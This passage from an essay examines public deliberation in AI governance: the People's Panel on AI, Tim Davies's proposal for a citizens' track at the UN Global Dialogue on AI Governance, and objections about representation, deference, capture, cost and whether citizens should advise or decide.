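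The members' own words are more mixed. Only three of the ten words Davies reported from the first Zoom call ("frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation") clearly express fear. After Wednesday's sessions one member was "still on the fence", with different hopes and concerns from before. Another had decided to embrace AI because it was "not going away", which sounds partly like resignation. Others did become more hopeful, but without a comparison group it is impossible to know whether learning about limits was the cause. They had also spent the week talking to friendly scientists and having people listen to them. Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), an opinion piece by a later advisory panel that included some former members, says that some of that panel had become more optimistic and others more concerned.

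Some of the limits the members met in 2023 have largely gone. Chatbots now routinely search the web, so they can name the current prime minister or report the weather, although their underlying models are still trained on data that stops at a certain date. If the members were reassured by the gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge, people trying today's systems might feel less hopeful. Tennison and Davies also thought hope came from having a say in how AI is used, which does not depend on the technology being weak.

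### Follow-up to March 2024

Most members wanted to continue. Two of them, Sharif Hassan and Janet Wiegold, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December with a discussion of the recommendations (Davies, 2023, *Digital Ethics Summit 2023*). In January several joined discussions about AI in schools. The group also held monthly Zoom meetings, which Connected by Data had not planned for and promised to support only until the end of March 2024 (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7*). By supporting these meetings, Connected by Data carried out part of the panel's fifth recommendation itself.

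At the online discussion on 7 March, Wiegold said that members had woken at 3am during the week to write down questions, and that several called the experience life changing. Later that month Margaret Colling told AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference, that she would never have expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject (Computer Weekly, *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*). The slides for the session, *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), list the government's technology department as a contributor alongside the panel.

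In its bulletins and March write-up, Connected by Data reported no government response to the panel's seven recommendations. The write-up still listed getting policymakers to take them seriously as a challenge. At AI UK, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, took a question about opportunities for meaningful public engagement. She was not responding to the panel, but said she knew of no consultation process that would provide it, and that one would be "very interesting". Tennison had noticed the same problem in December, when she was hearing more calls for a public voice in AI, including in the summit's own roundtable summaries, but still saw "a massive gap" between those calls and the practical steps needed to act on them.

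## Davies's case for public deliberation in AI governance, and the objections

Since the People's Panel, Davies has worked on how public deliberation could become a regular part of AI governance, mostly with co-authors. He has not laid out his case as a formal argument, but four premises recur in what he has written alone and with others:

1. Choices about AI involve values as well as technical facts.
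2. People who live with AI's effects know things about them that experts do not.
3. Members of the public can judge these choices once they have had time to learn and discuss.
4. Institutions that govern AI without the people affected lack legitimacy.

He concludes that public deliberation should have a permanent place in AI governance, from individual schools up to the United Nations (UN).

When a hospital chooses software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, engineers can measure how often the software misses an emergency, but they can't measure how much longer other patients should wait to prevent one such miss. A patient who speaks little English may know that people like her describe pain in words the software misreads. The People's Panel is modest evidence that if she and other patients spent a weekend with doctors and engineers, they could probably give the hospital useful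 advice.

The fourth premise combines a moral claim with a prediction. In the white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), Davies and three co-authors write that AI governance without public involvement will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". These are separate claims, because people can protest against legitimate policies and leave illegitimate ones unchallenged. As evidence of public demand, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a submission to the UN that Davies published, cites a KPMG survey in which 70% of people across 42 countries thought AI regulation necessary. In Britain, support for AI laws rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. These figures show that people want rules, but many may be happy for parliaments to write them.

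Unions, courts and elections can also bring affected people into decisions, so the premises do not by themselves justify choosing mini-publics. Davies also argues for deliberation on the grounds that people's views are more useful after they have learned about an issue and heard from others.

Tennison and Davies added in their essay that many decisions about AI depend on local context and need local dialogue. A village primary school and a large city college could sensibly adopt different rules on chatbots. The UN submission calls this subsidiarity, the principle that affected communities should make decisions at the lowest possible level, within universal human rights. Its best example is a 2025 project for England's education ministry, which gave teachers a toolkit for classroom discussions about generative AI. More than 1,000 students contributed in six weeks, many stressing their relationships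 with teachers, and the ministry changed its standards for AI in schools. This account comes from people who worked on the project, but it identifies a specific official decision that changed.

### From one summit to a standing citizens' track

The People's Panel covered a single summit. In 2024 Davies co-wrote *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on five ways to involve citizens worldwide. *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (Davies and Colom, 2025) describes approaches ranging from online tools to having citizens in the conference room.

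Collective intelligence tools can reach the most people. Thousands might answer questions online and vote on one another's statements, while software searches for points of agreement to pass to a summit's hosts. But people without internet access cannot join, and voting on a statement takes far less thought than discussing it.

In distributed dialogues, local groups in many countries discuss the same questions and send their conclusions to a central team, which reports to a global meeting. People can take part in their own language without travelling. But the groups may consist of whoever turns up, and the central team has a lot of discretion in deciding what hundreds of meetings had in common.

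A citizens' review would apply the People's Panel's format to a global meeting and advise both delegates and the wider public, but its members may report after delegates have finished negotiating. Citizen rapporteurs would attend the talks and could speak to delegates directly. But a handful of citizens among thousands of officials would be easy to overlook and could hardly reflect the range of world opinion.

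A global citizens' assembly is the most demanding approach. The Global Citizens Assembly brought together 100 randomly selected people for an assembly linked to COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. They spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and then made policy recommendations. The UN submission presents this as proof that such an assembly can "dock into global decision making", but does not name a decision at COP30 that the assembly changed.

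Davies and Colom wrote their article just after the UN had launched a scientific panel of independent experts who assess AI's effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. They compared the two bodies to the UN's climate science panel and its annual climate conferences, which they thought had suffered from leaving out people with direct experience of climate change.

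Davies and Colom wanted the scientific panel to study AI's social and environmental effects and public attitudes to it, and to include members with the expertise to do so. An earlier review had found over 320 pieces of evidence on what people think of AI, but the evidence was of mixed quality and had gaps on marginalised groups. They also wanted a "robust standing mechanism" to bring members of the public into the Dialogue's meetings.

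The citizens' track is a plan for that mechanism. At a March 2026 meeting described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to* (2026), Davies proposed a position paper, a collection of past cases and a presence in Geneva. The position paper became the July 2026 white paper, which he wrote with colleagues from the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation. They ask leaders of AI governance to create docking points, defined places in an official process where findings from public deliberation must be heard and considered. They also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global meetings, and ask practitioners to share reliable teaching materials.

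The accompanying case book covers more than 80 processes with over 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Some of these participants may not have deliberated, since Davies had also invited studies of public attitudes (*Citizens' Track on AI Update*, 2026).

### How a local concern could reach the UN

Here is an invented example of the citizens' track at work. Clinics in a rural district of Peru start using a chatbot to advise patients, and it often misunderstands people who speak Quechua. Forty residents hold a community assembly over three evenings. They question a nurse and an engineer, and conclude that suppliers should test medical chatbots in every language their patients speak. In Connected by Data's project overview, *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes community assemblies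 as longer and more structured than a community conversation, but much less formal than a citizens' assembly.

The clinics could act on this immediately. The residents also send their conclusion to the citizens' track, whose organisers find that assemblies in Kenya and Nepal have raised the same problem. One docking point comes before the next UN Dialogue, when its co-chairs consider findings from public deliberation as they set the agenda. Another is a speaking slot in the session on safe and trustworthy AI, where a resident explains the problem and delegates respond. Afterwards the organisers tell the district what delegates said and whether any government has acted.

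The UN submission suggests both kinds of docking point and tracking how public input affects the discussion. Even if every step worked, nobody at the Dialogue could order the chatbot's supplier to do anything. The residents would have to hope that a health ministry heard them and changed its purchasing rules.

### The 2026 UN Dialogue and the plans for 2027

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance above 3,000, including more than 1,000 organisations. Mosquera (2026) reports in *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* that six months of consultations had produced over 1,500 contributions. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and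 civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

By these measures the Dialogue was much more open than Bletchley, but it was still mainly a meeting of governments and organisations. Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs' four areas of convergence, which include "multistakeholder engagement" but not public deliberation.

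The citizens' track reached Geneva through side events. Davies presented the white paper at a breakfast roundtable, and supporters held a workshop on 8 July, after the Dialogue had ended. The workshop was part of a day of meetings with 180 attendees, 19 of whom represented governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

The team also ran a booth at a nearby AI exhibition. Davies's colleague Emily Macaulay wrote in Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) that few visitors had any power over the UN process. Some thought "Citizens' Track" was an AI tool for tracking people's citizenship status.

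The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Switzerland will then host the Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley, on 21 and 22 June. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, promises in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) to consult governments, businesses, researchers and civil society beforehand. It does not mention citizens chosen by lottery, although the format could include them. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists a symposium on participatory AI alongside the summit. Davies was on the symposium's programme committee in 2026, so he and his colleagues should be nearby.

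### Representation, expertise and deference

Critics of mini-publics often begin with the groups' small size. If 5% of a population holds some view, a randomly drawn group of 12 people has a 54% chance of including nobody who holds it, while for a group of 100 the chance is below 1%. Even a group of 100 drawn at random from the whole world would have a 37% chance of including nobody from a country with 1% of the world's people. Organisers can balance the group by region, but not for every opinion or experience.

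One reply is that a mini-public is for finding reasons and proposals, and a survey can then show how many people agree. If one member points out that a chatbot misreads her language, her point may be sound even if few people share her experience. This reply works well when a panel reports problems, but it is weaker when a panel says what "the public" wants or has to choose between groups with conflicting interests.

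Mini-publics also depend on the experts who brief them. Organisers can influence the result through their choice of speakers, and members new to the subject may not notice who is missing. Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting speakers who disagree, letting members request others and publishing the materials. Ministers rely on experts too, although they usually have staff who can look for a second opinion.

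The citizens' track could make this problem worse. In *tim weeknotes* (2026), Davies writes about giving community assemblies ready-made content on AI. This would save small groups a lot of work, but a slanted briefing could influence hundreds of assemblies at once. Their conclusions would then seem to confirm each other independently, even though they agreed partly because they had used the same briefing.

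The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a more fundamental objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members of a mini-public are supposed to change their minds as they learn. The more they do so, the less their opinions resemble those of people who have not been through the same process. If a government simply adopts their recommendations, everyone else has to defer to a few people they did not elect and whose reasoning they may not share. A panel member who is the same age as a voter and comes from the same town may still have voted against everything the voter believes. Lafont still sees a use for mini-publics that inform public debate or challenge official policy.

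Her objection has less force against the citizens' track, because docking points would oblige officials to hear the findings but not to adopt them. Community assemblies could also let more people learn for themselves. But 300 assemblies of 40 people would involve about one person in 700,000 worldwide, so almost everyone would still be hearing about someone else's deliberation.

### Capture, cost and official indifference

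An institution can hold a public dialogue to look responsive and then carry on as before, and a company can pay for one while keeping control of the question. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) consider Meta's and Anthropic's projects a promising start. That could be true even if the companies also gained good publicity. The important test is whether a company will let participants consider options that would cost it money, such as not releasing a product.

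Davies and Colom accept that industry could help pay for citizens' input to the Dialogue, but acknowledge the risk of co-option. At the workshop in Geneva, participants suggested diverse funding sources and local funding to protect independence. Government funding carries this risk too. The Swiss foreign ministry provided some of the citizens' track's seed funding and is an organiser of the 2027 summit that the track hopes to influence. That may help the proposal be considered, but it could make the track's organisers reluctant to criticise the summit.

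Global deliberation needs translators, facilitators and travel, or many local partners, and AI may have changed by the time participants report. The People's Panel showed that some forms of deliberation can be quick. An AI coding agent also helped Davies build the case book's website within his budget, although he was "slightly less comfortable" about that. Running hundreds of assemblies would be harder. At the end of July 2026, about nine months before the New York Dialogue, Davies wrote that the next steps had no dedicated budget and that he was planning a delivery unit and looking for funders.

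Some supporters of public deliberation would rather fund assemblies below the global level. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) propose local and regional assemblies, as well as citizens' assemblies on European Union policy. In its summary of their paper, DemocracyNext objects that a global assembly would have no public authority "with teeth" to carry out its recommendations. Davies's answer is to connect local assemblies to global meetings, so that communities gain something even if the UN does little. This is a persuasive argument for the local assemblies, but a weaker one for funding their connection to global meetings.

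Official bodies may ignore the results even when they have the power to act on them. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno found in a 2025 study of Australia, Colombia and the United States that few people responded when governments asked for comments on AI policy, and that officials did little to show how they had used the responses. Anyone could comment without deliberating, so a mini-public might have produced more useful advice, but that would not make officials any more willing to follow it.

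Davies's main remedies are docking points and reports back to participants. These would make it harder for officials to overlook a recommendation unnoticed, but officials could still listen politely and do nothing, particularly at a meeting that, as Aneja and Gupta point out, has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments.

### Should citizens advise or decide?

The People's Panel wanted citizens to share in decisions, whereas Connected by Data later expected reviews to bring influence but not necessarily power. Davies's joint work contains both ideas. He and Colom called for "shared decision-making", while in the white paper he and his co-authors ask officials to "hear, consider and engage with" the results of deliberation. The white paper also calls for accountability through "hard civic power", which suggests a public role that goes beyond giving advice.

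The difference matters because officials can reject advice whenever it is inconvenient. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing a "right to AI", draws on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks types of participation by how much power people gain. Arnstein placed consultation on the middle rungs, as a form of tokenism, because participants have no assurance that anything will change. A docking point without further obligations would probably belong there too. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for more in its own submission, which Davies quoted. It said public deliberation "must feed directly into governance decisions".

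The best argument for keeping citizens' panels advisory is that voters can remove a government but not a panel. A panel that recommends a costly retraining scheme does not have to cut another budget to pay for it, or face the people who lose out. Lafont's objection is also strongest when a panel's decision is final.

One option in between is to require officials to publish a reasoned reply by a fixed date. In the Paris Citizens' Assembly, citizens and legislators draft policy together, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Oregon's reviews leave the decision to all voters, which largely answers the complaint about deference.

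The right balance also depends on the institution. A headteacher can promise to adopt whatever chatbot policy a group of parents, pupils and teachers agrees on. The UN Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so it cannot offer citizens a comparable share in decisions. Davies's position is most consistent if "shared decision-making" applies mainly to schools, councils and workplaces, and docking points apply mainly to global meetings, although he has not made this distinction himself.

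That would still leave out many decisions about frontier AI. A few companies decide when to train and release the most capable models, and a few national governments could stop them. Community assemblies have no authority over those companies, and neither does the Dialogue, from which the United States was largely absent in 2026. Citizens could share in these decisions only if a company or a national government gave up some of its power.
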